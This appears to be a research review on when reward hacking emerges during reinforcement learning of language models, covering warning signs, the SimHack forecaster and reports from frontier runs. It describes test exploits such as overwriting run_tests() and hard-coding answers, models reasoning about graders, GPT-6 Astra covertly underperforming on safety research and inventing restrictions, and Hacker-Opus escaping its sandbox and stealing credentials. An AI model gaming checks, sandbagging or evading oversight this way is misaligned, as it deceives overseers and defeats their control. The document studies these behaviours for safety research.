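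The explanation is plausible and fits the two late self-praise runs, but it rests on only six runs, and the odds ratio doesn't account for how common a feature is initially. Wang and colleagues also repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the relationship held, but their numbers don't support this across the two datasets. With both bonuses, the rewarded words on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the fixed structure on VerInstruct, yet the model exploited them 183 to 192 steps earlier.

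A larger bonus made the onset earlier, moving it from step 133 to step 70 for the words on HealthBench and from step 316 to step 262 for the structure on VerInstruct. It made little difference to how quickly the structure spread afterwards. At every bonus size, the structure took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of high-scoring responses, a rise in log-odds of 0.004 per step. With the standard bonus, the words on HealthBench went from 20 to 60 per cent in 18 steps, a rise in log-odds of 0.10 per step. When asked directly, the model produced the required structure only 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features. A feature that is hard to produce may therefore spread slowly even after the model has begun to produce it.

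### Signs before the behaviour

Early evidence suggested that reward hacking might begin without warning. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents with nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood sugar control and a video game. As the agents became more capable, true performance got worse in five cases, abruptly in four of them. In one traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp so the others could drive faster. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating visible trends would not predict every such case.

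The abrupt changes they found were between networks of different sizes, not within a single run. Later studies of language models have tracked exploits step by step and found that some begin suddenly and others gradually, as the ranges in CHERRL show. They have also looked for signs in the model that appear before the behaviour does.

Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with three planted exploits, such as returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. They classed a response as a hack if it scored at least 80 per cent on the flawed tests and below 10 per cent on the complete ones. At each checkpoint they showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded the replies.

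The scores for the three questions passed a threshold of 0.25 at about steps 27, 47 and 103. Sustained hacking began at about step 164. A combined score, the share of known hacks for which the model did well on all three questions, passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. (The group calls this ability PRIME, which has nothing to do with the company Prime Intellect.)

The combined score also contained information that the hacking rate did not. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5 per cent of responses were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5 per cent if the score was low and 37 per cent if it was high. This is the best evidence so far that something measurable changes before hacking becomes common.

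This is weaker evidence about the discovery of exploits. In one example from Beigi and colleagues, the model already used the equality trick at step 40, and in its reasoning it treated the result as a correct solution. By step 140, the model wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. The later signs therefore came after the model had found at least one exploit, and were a warning that the exploit would spread. The early rise at step 27 may be part of learning to code, since a model that gets better at programming should also get better at judging programs.

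Ordinary testing might have given a similar warning. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and later fell to 12 per cent, while the pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86 per cent. Anyone with reliable tests for even a sample of the problems could have seen the two pass rates diverge. The 40-step lead also depends on the choice of thresholds, and it would shrink if hacking were considered to begin at 5 per cent of responses.

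Hacking doesn't always follow a high score. Beigi and colleagues took a model that had begun hacking and switched it to the correct reward. Its hacking rate fell from 40 to 3 per cent within 80 steps, but its score stayed at about 0.73. After they restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps. The score seems to measure whether a model can recognise and explain an exploit, but whether the model uses one depends on the reward.

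Model size mattered here too. After the same training, the hacking rate was 8 per cent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 48 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and 65 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model. The absence of hacking in a small model is therefore weak evidence that a larger one won't hack, at least for exploits that require some understanding of the tests. Prime Intellect's 1-billion-parameter model learned to write "silver" or "copper" without needing any such understanding.

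### Exploits that nobody planted

Beigi and colleagues needed examples of successful hacks to measure the warning score, and they had them because they had planted the exploits. A developer who had such examples for a real environment would probably fix the flaw. The score would be useful for exploits that nobody knows about, but the evidence for that case is indirect.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. The group also trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activations, and these worked almost as well on a kind of exploit left out of their training data as on the others. When the researchers blocked two of the three exploits in a model that was already hacking, its ability to explain the third rose 12 to 17 steps before it began using that exploit more. But all of these exploits trick the same test program in closely related ways. An unknown exploit could work quite differently,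 or the model might never identify it as a trick, as happened with the equality object at step 40.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the prompts, responses and scores from a finished run and looks for a suspicious change. Without being told about the planted bias, it placed the onset within 20 steps of the reference on average across the six runs. Simpler monitors, which judged sampled responses one step at a time, flagged nothing in three of the six. The agent succeeded because it compared early responses with late ones, so it needs a run in which the exploit has already spread.

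Researchers could combine the two approaches by asking the model the three questions about its own highest-scoring recent responses instead of a fixed set of known hacks. The answers might reveal an exploit while it is still rare, if the model has sampled it at all. None of these studies has tried this on a flaw that its researchers did not already know about.

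## Forecasting the onset of reward hacking before a run starts

The warning signs described so far appear only after training has begun. A developer choosing between recipes would rather know beforehand when hacking is likely to start. Deng and colleagues used a simulator called SimHack to test whether this is possible. They trained a small model several times with one recipe, fitted the simulator to the logs, and used it to predict when a larger model would begin to hack under recipes the simulator had not seen.

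Repeated runs of the same recipe reach onset at different steps, so SimHack forecasts a distribution of steps. Onset here means the first step at which half of all responses are hacks. If a run never gets that far, Deng and colleagues count its last step as the onset.

### What the initial hacking rate can predict

A forecast would take less compute if it used only the share of hacks in the model's responses before training. Prime Intellect's experiments with hidden words partly support this approach, since rarer words generally took longer to spread. The company gives a rule of thumb for words that start in more than 1 per cent of responses: each doubling of the initial share saves three to five steps. Its measurements show no such regularity below 1 per cent, where a doubling saved about 2 steps between "copper" and "ocean" but more than 50 between "Tuesday" and "copper". The rule works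 best for exploits above 1 per cent, but developers need it least there because ordinary testing would probably find them.

The initial share can't be the only factor even in these experiments. With the same model, prompts and hidden bonus, the hidden word took between 38 and 77 steps to reach half of all responses under different ways of scoring the visible task. It spread fastest when a response had to pass every check to earn the visible reward. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

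Deng and colleagues found a case where a model took longer to reach onset despite hacking more often before training. They don't isolate the cause, but GRPO reinforces rare successes more strongly than common ones, so it would reinforce hacks less in a model that already solves most of its problems, even if that model hacks more often at the start.

The two findings are compatible because Prime Intellect changed only the word, while Deng and colleagues compared different models and recipes. The initial rate is informative when the rest of the recipe stays the same.

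Lyu and colleagues made forecasts under roughly those conditions. From their main runs they estimated the onset step t from the exposure x, the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start:

t ≈ 281 / x^1.03

They then recorded predictions for six new runs before training. In one run, an exposure of 3.33 gave a predicted onset at step 82, with a 90 per cent window from step 44 to step 153. The actual onset was at step 60. All six onsets fell inside their windows, and exposure also identified the right exploit each time.

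But the windows are wide, with the last step of each about 3.5 times the first, and all six onsets came early, at 62 to 73 per cent of the predicted step. The fine-tuning data contained 14 kinds of exploit for the main runs and two for the new runs, which alone may have shifted the timing. The formula also has no term for the learning rate, the number of responses per problem or the order of the problems, so it can't compare recipes that differ in these settings.

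### Simulating a run

For each training problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities that a response is correct, a hack, or something else, such as an ordinary wrong answer. The starting values come from sampling the model before reinforcement learning. At each simulated step, SimHack takes the problems that the recipe schedules, randomly draws the required number of responses from these probabilities, and then updates the probabilities. The simulation itself doesn't run a language model, so it needs only an ordinary processor.

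The update works on log-odds relative to the "other" category, ln(p/p_other). Let Δ be the total change in this quantity since training began, with one value for correct responses and one for hacks. Leaving out some details, each step changes it to

Δ_new = Δ + A·Δ + b

The multiplicative term A strengthens or weakens the change built up so far, and the additive term b shifts the log-odds directly. Both depend on the responses sampled in that step and on their advantages.

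Here is one update with invented numbers. A problem currently gets 20 per cent correct responses, 5 per cent hacks and 75 per cent other. Training has so far raised the log-odds of a correct response by 0.3 and those of a hack by 0.5. Suppose the current batch gives A = 0.1 and b = 0.05 for correct responses, and A = 0.2 and b = 0.30 for hacks. The changes are

correct: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.08

hack: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.30 = 0.40

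The odds of a correct response relative to "other" become (0.20/0.75) · e^0.08 = 0.289, and the odds of a hack become (0.05/0.75) · e^0.40 = 0.099. "Other" is 1, so the three sum to 1.388. Dividing each by that total gives 20.8 per cent correct, 7.2 per cent hacks and 72.0 per cent other.

The onset of hacking depends partly on which responses happen to be sampled. If each response to a problem has a 5 per cent chance of being a hack, a set of 16 contains no hacks 44 per cent of the time, and the problem then contributes nothing to the spread of hacking in that step. A few early draws can move the onset considerably, so Deng and colleagues simulated each recipe 100 times to get a distribution of onset times.

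A hack on one problem also changes the probabilities on others. To model this, SimHack gives each problem two short lists of numbers, one for how strongly its responses affect other problems and one for how strongly other problems affect it. A separate effect for every pair of the 992 problems would require nearly a million numbers for each behaviour. The fitting procedure chooses the values that make the behaviour recorded in the real runs most likely. The full version also scales each update by the learning rate and smooths it over recent steps, much as momentum does in an optimizer.

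### The test on eight recipes

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs covering 33 recipes. The runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours and produced more than 19 million responses. The tasks are LeetCode programming exercises, each with one of two loopholes. In the "overwrite" version, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will grade the solution, and the model can supply its own version of that function. In the "lazy" version, a solution earns full reward if it passes the example tests shown in the prompt, so the model can hard-code their answers. In both versions, a successful hack earns the same reward as a correct solution.

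For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten overwrite runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, all with the same recipe. They then predicted the onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter version and compared the predictions with ten real runs of each recipe. One was the reference recipe, and the other seven changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of responses per problem.

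As a benchmark, they estimated the onset from real runs of the target recipe. They split the ten runs at random, used five to predict the median onset of the other five, and repeated this 100 times. SimHack's average error was 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for the five real runs. It also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

| Target recipe (4-billion-parameter model) | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
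|---|---|---|
| Random order 1 | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order 2 (the reference recipe) | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Problems with most initial hacks first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Problems with most initial hacks last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 responses per problem instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 responses per problem instead of 16 | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |

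The zeros in the last row probably mean that hacking hardly ever reached half of all responses at the lower learning rate, in simulated or real runs, so the last step counted as the onset. Predicting this correctly is useful, but it doesn't forecast when hacking begins. Without that row, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 per cent. If the recipe in that row ranked last in both the forecasts and the real runs, the rank correlation across the other seven would be about 0.78 for SimHack and 0.50 for the real runs.

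A cautious developer would care more about the runs in which hacking starts early than about the median, so Deng and colleagues also predicted the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. They scored these forecasts with a loss that penalises late forecasts four times as heavily as early ones, so a forecast 10 per cent too late and one 40 per cent too early both score 0.08. SimHack had almost no advantage, with an average loss of 0.079 compared with 0.083 for the five real runs. The real runs did better on three of the seven recipes with non-zero losses.

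### How a simulator can beat real runs

A simulator fitted to a different model can predict when hacking will start under a recipe better than five runs of that recipe can, because the onset varies widely between runs and five is a small sample. When the problems with the most initial hacks came last, the median onset in one set of five runs differed from the median in the other five by 45 per cent on average, although both sets used the same recipe.

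Suppose a recipe's onset steps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. The median of five runs then misses the true median by about 13 steps on average. Using that median to predict the median of another five runs gives an average error of about 18 steps, because both medians are noisy. A forecaster who knew the true median would still be wrong by about 13 steps on average, because the median used for checking is noisy, but this error is almost 30 per cent smaller than the error of a forecast from five real runs.

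SimHack can get close to the true value because it learns from far more data than a handful of onset steps. Each reference run contributes tens of thousands of outcomes, one for every response at every step. Averaging over the 100 simulations then removes most of the sampling randomness.

This doesn't fully explain the result, since SimHack's error was 52 per cent lower than that of the real runs, a larger reduction than even a perfect forecast would achieve in the example. Luck is one possible reason, as only seven recipes contributed any error. Another may be that the error measure tends to favour early forecasts. It divides by the observed onset, so predicting step 200 when the onset is at step 100 counts as a 100 per cent error, while predicting step 100 when the onset is at step 200 counts as only 50 per cent. The comparison is good evidence that SimHack captures something real about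 these recipes, but it doesn't establish that simulation is generally twice as accurate as five real runs.

### Choosing an order of problems

Once fitted, the simulator can compare many recipes with almost no further compute. Deng and colleagues designed several problem orders by hand that they hoped would delay hacking, simulated them, and chose four to try in real training. On average, hacking began 96.6 per cent later with these than with four simpler orders: random, easiest first, problems with the most initial hacks first, and problems with the most initial hacks last. The share of correct, honest solutions before onset was 4.7 per cent higher in relative terms. Across all eight orders, simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

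It is hard to tell how much of that delay came from the simulator. All the candidates were designed to delay hacking, and there is no comparison with the ones SimHack ranked lower. The easiest-first order also reached onset earlier than many of the others, which lowers the average that the new orders had to beat. The correlation is better evidence for the simulator than the size of the delay is.

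Deng and colleagues say the new orders allow longer training "without hacking", but they define onset as the point where half of the responses are hacks. A model whose training stops just before that point has already learned the exploit. Someone who wants a model that rarely hacks would need a forecast for a much lower threshold, and Deng and colleagues tested only the 50% threshold.

The early onset with the easiest-first order fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploits took hold only on hard problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, where correct solutions compete less with hacks. They also found that sampling more responses per problem can make hacking start after fewer steps, though not necessarily after fewer responses, since each step then contains more responses.

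Deng and colleagues also used the fitted simulator to rank the problems in the lazy version by how strongly a hack on one spreads to the rest. The top-ranked problem asked for the number of ways to colour a grid, and a typical hack returned the right number for three particular grid sizes and 0 for every other. Before training, wrong solutions that happened to pass the examples were more common than blatant hard-coding, but hard-coding eventually took over. Removing the top-ranked problems and training again would test the ranking, but Deng and colleagues report real runs only for the reordered problems.

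### Where the forecast applies

All the error figures above come from the overwrite loophole. For the lazy loophole, Deng and colleagues refitted the simulator to five runs of the small model and compared its forecast with five runs of the larger model on the same problems in the same order. They did not try to predict one loophole from runs with the other.

Forecasting when reward hacking will start in a new environment requires runs in which a smaller model has already hacked there, and a detector that recognises the hacks. A developer with both could often fix the flaw that the hacks exploit instead. Deng and colleagues reply that fixing every loophole in advance becomes unrealistic as environments grow more complex, and that penalising detected hacks can teach a model to hide them. On that view, delaying the onset of hacking is useful even when the developer knows about the flaw. However,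 the forecast does not cover hacks that the detector misses.

SimHack also can't be applied to problems that were absent from its reference runs, because it learns from those runs how each problem influences the others. Adding a few hundred exercises to the pool would require new reference runs.

The larger model had almost seven times as many parameters as the smaller one, but both belong to the same family and were trained on the same kind of task by updating only a small set of added weights (LoRA). Some exploits need abilities that a small model lacks, and for those, a simulator would be fitted to runs that contain very little of the process it is supposed to predict.

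The test also doesn't extend to longer training. The 4-billion-parameter runs in the overwrite collection averaged 193 steps, and those of the smaller model averaged 239. A run of the larger model took about 3.7 times as many GPU-hours, but only because each step took more compute. SimHack therefore predicts one short run from other short runs. Predicting an onset at step 3,000 would require thousands of simulated updates, and small errors in the fitted terms could build up. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that even within the tested range, the simulated onsets don't match the real ones in every setting, though they usually shift in the right direction.

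Compute is less of an obstacle, but the method needs more of it than first appears. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for a single run of the larger model. To measure the larger model's starting probabilities, Deng and colleagues also sampled 1,024 responses to each of the 992 problems, about a million in total and roughly 20 times as many as in one of its training runs. They mention this extra compute but don't quantify it. If sampling accounts for half of a training run's time, this step would take about 500 GPU-hours, so someone interested in a single recipe would do better to run it five times. The simulator is worthwhile when there are many recipes to compare, and fewer initial samples might be enough.

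### Loopholes too rare to measure

The overwrite loophole is fairly easy to discover. It appears to come from *Steering RL Training*, a project that used the same exercise and almost the same settings. In that project, the 4-billion-parameter model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of responses before training, which is about one attempt every four steps at 256 responses per step. Hacking took over within roughly 80 to 100 steps in all the observed runs with the loophole left open. The model is practically certain to find the exploit in such an environment, so the useful forecast is how fast it will spread.

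If an exploit occurs once in a million responses, Deng and colleagues' initial sample would be expected to contain one example, so nearly every problem would have an estimated hacking rate of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is undefined, SimHack replaces zeros with a small positive number, and the forecast would depend heavily on the number users chose.

EleutherAI used importance sampling to try to estimate the rate of such rare exploits without waiting for them to occur. The group started a model's reasoning with a few words that steer it towards an exploit, let the model continue, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. To get natural-sounding openings, the group took them from the reasoning of a copy of the model fine-tuned on known exploits. If the copy writes a certain opening one time in 10, the original model would write it one time in 10,000, and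 20 per cent of the original's continuations contain an exploit, the corrected estimate is 0.2 × (0.0001/0.1), or 0.02 per cent.

Early in training, the estimates were far too low. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated a rate of 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 in 10,000. If training raises an exploit's log-odds by 0.05 per step, as in the previous section's simplified example, underestimating the initial rate by a factor of 100,000 makes the predicted onset 230 steps too late.

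The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The trend over just the first few checkpoints separated the six kinds of exploit that later became common from ten cases in which an exploit did not. EleutherAI considers this test too easy, because most of those ten cases came from models trained on unrelated data. All of the models were trained by supervised fine-tuning, so nobody knows yet whether the trend would be as informative in reinforcement learning.

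The estimates were too low because the first exploits looked like accidents, which openings about cheating seldom reproduce. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind real exploits for words such as "cheat" or "bypass". At an early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits came from reasoning with no such word, compared with 32 of 192 at a later one. Before training, a developer who searches a model's reasoning for an intention to cheat could therefore miss the responses that later develop into reward hacking.

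## What reports from large training runs show

Nobody outside the large laboratories has been able to try these forecasting methods on a frontier run, so most evidence about such runs comes from what their developers choose to publish. Sometimes they publish a curve, which shows the same measurement at many points in training. More often they publish an endpoint, a measurement of the finished model. An endpoint can't show whether a behaviour grew steadily, appeared suddenly or came from a different stage of training.

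### Scores and reasoning habits

In April 2026, Meta published curves for Muse Spark, a closed-weights model. In one plot, pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems both rose in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps. Since pass@16 rose too, the model doesn't seem to have become more reliable at the cost of variety. Like the straight lines that Cheng and colleagues fitted, the plot can't show where the gains would end.

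Meta also penalised Muse Spark for using too many reasoning tokens. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model first improved by reasoning longer, and the penalty later shortened its reasoning. Meta did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data, so other groups can't repeat the start of the run at a smaller scale and check what forecast that would have given.

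DeepSeek's published curves for R1-Zero show that the word "wait", which often marks a point where the model reconsiders, was almost absent early in training. It appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000 and became much more common after step 8,000. A run of 5,000 steps would have shown little sign of this increase. But DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length at step 8,200, so the curve doesn't show how much of the increase came from longer training and how much from the higher limit.

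The habit probably predates the training. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traces "wait" through several series of checkpoints and argues that reasoning models inherit the word from their starting models. One series comes from Olmo 3's RL-Zero run, which has public checkpoints up to step 1,900 and a final one from a later, undocumented step. If the argument also holds for R1-Zero, the late surge in its use of "wait" amplified a habit that would already have appeared in a large enough sample from the starting model.

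ProRL also published curves, and found that its small model kept improving over about 2,000 steps, though unevenly. On some tasks the model kept solving new problems until the end, on others progress levelled off early, and on some mathematics benchmarks the range of problems it could solve at all narrowed. When validation scores stalled or fell, the developers reset the optimizer and the reference model, a copy that the trained model is penalised for drifting too far from. When the model began repeating its answers without stopping, they changed the reward to penalise this, and near the end they doubled the length limit. The 2,000 steps are therefore a series of hand-adjusted stages, and a curve fitted to the first stage would have forecast a run that kept that stage's settings throughout, which the developers did not do.

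### Reasoning about the grader

The most detailed curves for a safety-relevant behaviour come from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, examined checkpoints from a capabilities-only part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They define metagaming as reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. In one example, the model considers lying in a survey, then notes that a hidden evaluation might compare its answers.

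On alignment tests, the share of responses in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although the training included no alignment tasks. This share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because it also occurred in a scenario where reasoning length hardly changed.

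A developer who watched only the model's actions would have missed all this, because the rate of misaligned actions in the survey scenario fluctuated without a clear trend and successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very rare.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether beliefs about the grader actually change what o3 does. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented articles and papers. One copy learned that graders reward a certain Python construction while OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative, and the other copy learned the reverse. Their measure is

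grader gap = (rate of the construction in copy 1) − (rate of the construction in copy 2)

If copy 1 uses the construction in 80 per cent of its programs and copy 2 uses it in 30 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points towards the grader's preference. The gap is zero if the model ignores both preferences and negative if it follows the leadership's.

The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed near zero. In a task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor, the late checkpoint's honesty also depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, while the early checkpoint behaved much the same regardless. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning changed what o3 responds to, not just how openly it talks about grading.

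Both sets of curves stop before safety training, which changed the results again. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the last capabilities checkpoint with the released model in several scenarios.

| Scenario | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to falsify safety logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Incentive to underperform on a test | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

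At the end of capabilities training, more than half of o3's responses in the first scenario included reasoning about oversight. Few of the released model's responses do, so someone who tested only that model would conclude that o3 hardly thinks about oversight there. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether safety training gave the model better reasons for its behaviour or taught it to keep reasoning about oversight out of the text.

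Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the opposite order of events. Relatively early in training, the model speculated about what an unnamed grader would check, even in tasks that didn't mention grading. For example, when asked to schedule a social media post, it listed what "the grader" would probably look for. Anthropic saw no clear instances of such overt reasoning in the final model. The card gives examples but no rates by step, so it doesn't show when the behaviour faded or which part of training removed it. The behaviour may also have become less visible without disappearing. As Højmark and colleagues note, a monitor of the model's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes.

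Extending the early trend in o3's capabilities run would have correctly predicted the rest of the run, but doing the same with Opus 4.8's early snapshots would have predicted growth in a behaviour that Anthropic later stopped seeing.

### Less work on safety research

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did less work on programming tasks when they looked like safety research. Its researchers took identical codebases and changed only the names, comments and documentation to make each task look like either safety or capabilities research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), Astra completed about 10 per cent of the hidden grading items under the safety framing and about 16 per cent under the capabilities framing. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

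Explicit refusals accounted for little of the gap. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account, reports a gap of 5 points after OpenAI excluded them, and 4.7 points after it also excluded responses whose reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every response with even a brief ethical doubt in its reasoning. Telling the model to be careful made the drop 50 per cent larger. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, thinks the simplest explanation is that the model finds these tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly.

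According to IT之家, the gap was almost zero early in Astra's reinforcement learning and gradually widened to 6 points. This trend within one run, which OpenAI disclosed, is better evidence than the comparison with Sol. But OpenAI did not find the exact cause. In certain tests, one of the graders used in training scored covertly reduced effort higher than an open refusal or a complete answer. A dataset of worked examples also made the model more likely to invent restrictions on what it was allowed to do. Subtracting the weight changes that came from that dataset removed the gap, but further experiments didn't show that the dataset alone explains the behaviour.

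The gap grew gradually, but that doesn't mean anyone could have forecast it. OpenAI noticed the problem in August because staff complained that Astra kept abandoning working solutions, and only then built the test that showed the trend. Similarly, the curves for o3 came from researchers looking for the origin of remarks that the released model had already made.

Even if the test had been available, the early part of the trend would have been hard to detect. Detecting a difference between 10 and 16 per cent with 80 per cent probability takes about 490 independent grading items under each framing, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. A gap of 3 points takes about 2,200. The real numbers would be higher because items from the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

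Most published comparisons are between finished models, which can hide a problem of this kind. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less likely overall than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The card for its successor, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), rates the new models about the same as Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles from their reports. Neither comparison shows when in training the differences arose.

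### From reward hacking to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a model that learned to cheat in coding environments the company uses for its own training. The researchers first taught the model about possible hacks, through synthetic documents or in the prompt, and then trained it on tasks that these hacks could exploit. The published curves for hacking and misalignment show that scores on unrelated misalignment tests rose sharply when the model learned to hack.

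In that setting, wider misbehaviour emerged without thousands of further steps once hacking had begun, so the onset of hacking could be used to forecast it. The study doesn't show how long a model would take to find the hacks by itself, because the documents and prompts supplied them.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the study with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. All four models learned to hack under most settings when the prompt described the hacks, even though the prompt also included an instruction not to use them. When the models' only information about the hacks came from documents, both Olmo models learned to use them and both GPT-OSS models did not. The models became misaligned much less consistently than they learned to hack. In the document runs, the average score across the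 misalignment tests reached 12.8 per cent for one run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and about 6 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter model. Much of this came from a single test about framing a colleague, on which the smaller model misbehaved up to 65 per cent of the time.

They measured misalignment after training on the documents but before reinforcement learning, and found that two of the four models had already become more misaligned, which Anthropic had not observed. They also trained models in the same way with the hacks disabled. The small Olmo model still drifted slightly towards misalignment, so a reader comparing only the start and end of training would have attributed to hacking a change that occurred without it.

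*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, larger experiment at Anthropic. The researchers trained an Opus-class model with large-scale reinforcement learning in 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The checkpoint it was trained from never made unauthorised attacks. In tests without a clear grader, however, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned, and the researchers found no evidence that it sought to preserve itself or sabotage research.

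Comparing these two checkpoints gives strong evidence that the training as a whole caused the attacks, but it doesn't show when they became likely. If that happened soon after hacking became likely, as it did for misalignment in the 2025 study, a much shorter run could have revealed the attacks. But if they emerge only after a long period of rewarded cheating, a short run would be falsely reassuring.

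### What changed besides the number of steps

Longer runs often also use better models and more varied environments. Reports from large runs seldom separate the effects of run length, model capability and environment variety, and an academic group needs to know which of these a failure depends on. If it depends mainly on the environments, a small group might reproduce it in a short run by building the right one. If it depends on the number of steps, the group needs more compute. If it depends on capability, even a long run of a small model may not show it.

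| Evidence | Form | What else differed or changed |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero's use of "wait" | Curve | Limit on response length |
| ProRL's scores | Curve | Reward, length limit, several resets |
| Meta's success rates | Curve | Reasoning length, under a penalty |
| o3's reasoning about graders | Curve | Capability, which training was meant to raise |
| Anthropic's 2025 study | Curve | Hacking and misalignment rose together |
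| GPT-6 Astra's safety work | Trend within the run | Capability |
| GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol | Endpoints | Model and training |
| Claude Opus 4.8's remarks about graders | Examples from early training, final model | Later training of every kind |
| Hacker-Opus | Start and end | Exposure to hackable environments |

Checkpoints from one run share the same architecture and pretraining, so comparing them is the cleanest available test of the effect of run length. This comparison still can't separate length from capability, because reinforcement learning is supposed to make the model more capable. To separate the two, a researcher could compare a large model trained briefly with a small one trained for longer, using checkpoints with equal test scores. If the small model shows more of the unwanted behaviour, the extra steps are a likely reason, though the difference in size could also explain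 it.

The control runs with the hacks disabled isolate the effect of the environment. Both versions train equally long from the same starting model, so any difference between them must come from the hacks or from chance. For capability, the closest evidence is Beigi and colleagues' comparison of three model sizes, in which larger models hacked more after the same training. These designs don't require a frontier model, but no published study at frontier scale varies all three factors one at a time.

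Environments also change during a large run for reasons unrelated to learning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes pausing a large reinforcement learning run and restarting it on 28 August 2026 with new safety and security requirements. In September, a different internal model found a way out of its offline training environment and reached a public chatbot. A monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The escape depended on a specific flaw in the network settings, and a curve of average reward would have given no warning of it. Once engineers fix the flaw, the rest of the run no longer tests the original setup.

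"Long" can also describe the task rather than the training run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) discusses a model that can work on one problem for a long time. Its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and during limited internal use it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. This is evidence that tests should include long tasks, but not that the failures arose late in training.

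### The dispute over access

Researchers at the laboratories make some of the case for frontier access. Qi and colleagues argue that reward hacking is very hard to remove when a model gets very large amounts of reinforcement learning, and will probably become harder to remove as models get smarter. Højmark and colleagues want developers to audit checkpoints for reward-seeking during training, not only after release. Outsiders can rarely do this because the popular model vendors don't release intermediate checkpoints from this stage of training, as *BODHI* (2026) points out. On this view, small experiments are informative about the failures of small models, which may not include the failures that matter most.

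Outsiders often lack information more than they lack compute. Measuring the grader gap requires only fine-tuning a few copies of a checkpoint, which takes far less compute than the run that produced the checkpoint. A laboratory could also publish the rate of a behaviour at each checkpoint without releasing any weights. Anthropic already collects much of the data needed for this. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions that the company reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts with automated summaries. Anthropic's system cards also say that the company considers trends during training when it assesses catastrophic capabilities, though most published results are for the final snapshot.

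Golechha and colleagues argue for cheap experiments. They treat a small misaligned model as biologists treat a laboratory animal, and reason that findings should carry over if the model became misaligned in roughly the way a future frontier model might. They had described their lack of access to Claude and Anthropic's environments as a blocker, so they built an open version and released it with its checkpoints. Work by Redwood Research, a safety organisation, also supports this approach. Redwood trained an open 120-billion-parameter model to hack rewards, and the model's grader gap on one coding preference rose from 33 to 86 points. A trait that grew over o3's training can therefore be produced deliberately in an open model and studied there.

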